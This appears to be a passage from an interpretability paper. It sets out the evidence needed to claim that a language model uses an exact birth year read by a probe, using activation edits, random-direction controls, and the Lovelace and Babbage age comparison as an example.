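Suppose a probe reads birth years without error for people who were not in its training data. To claim that the model uses the exact year, a researcher should edit Lovelace's activations so that the probe reads 1816, 1825 and many other years, and the model should answer with each of those years. The edits should work about as often as the model answers correctly without them, and edits of the same size in random directions should not work. If 300 edits on new people all gave the exact year, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. It would not be enough for the answer to rise, although several of the experiments described earlier counted that as a success.

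The network should also use the edited year when it answers other questions. Babbage was born in 1791, so he should still be older if Lovelace's year is changed to 1792, but she should be older if it is changed to 1790. Answers that do not depend on her birth year, such as her nationality, should stay the same. If the edit changes the stated year and also reverses the comparison when the new year is before 1791, the network is unlikely to be relying on a separate association for each question.

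If the model uses the birth year that the probe finds, removing that year from the activations should worsen answers that depend on it more than removing random directions does. The researcher should first check that later layers have not restored the year. If the edit replaces the year with a different one, the edited activations should resemble those for real people born in that year. For some names, the probe will read a wrong year from unedited activations, and the model should give the same wrong year. Correcting the activations should then correct the answer. Kadlčík and colleagues tried this kind of correction on a small scale by repairing four number embeddings.

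These requirements go beyond the criteria that Kantamneni and colleagues used for the oscillator, because a network can use a quantity without using it exactly. A claim about how precisely the network uses a quantity should match the smallest edit that produces the right answer. If changing 1815 to 1825 gives the right answer for 1825, but changing it to 1816 does not give the right answer for 1816, the evidence supports only the claim that the model uses the decade. The model may be getting the last digit from somewhere else.
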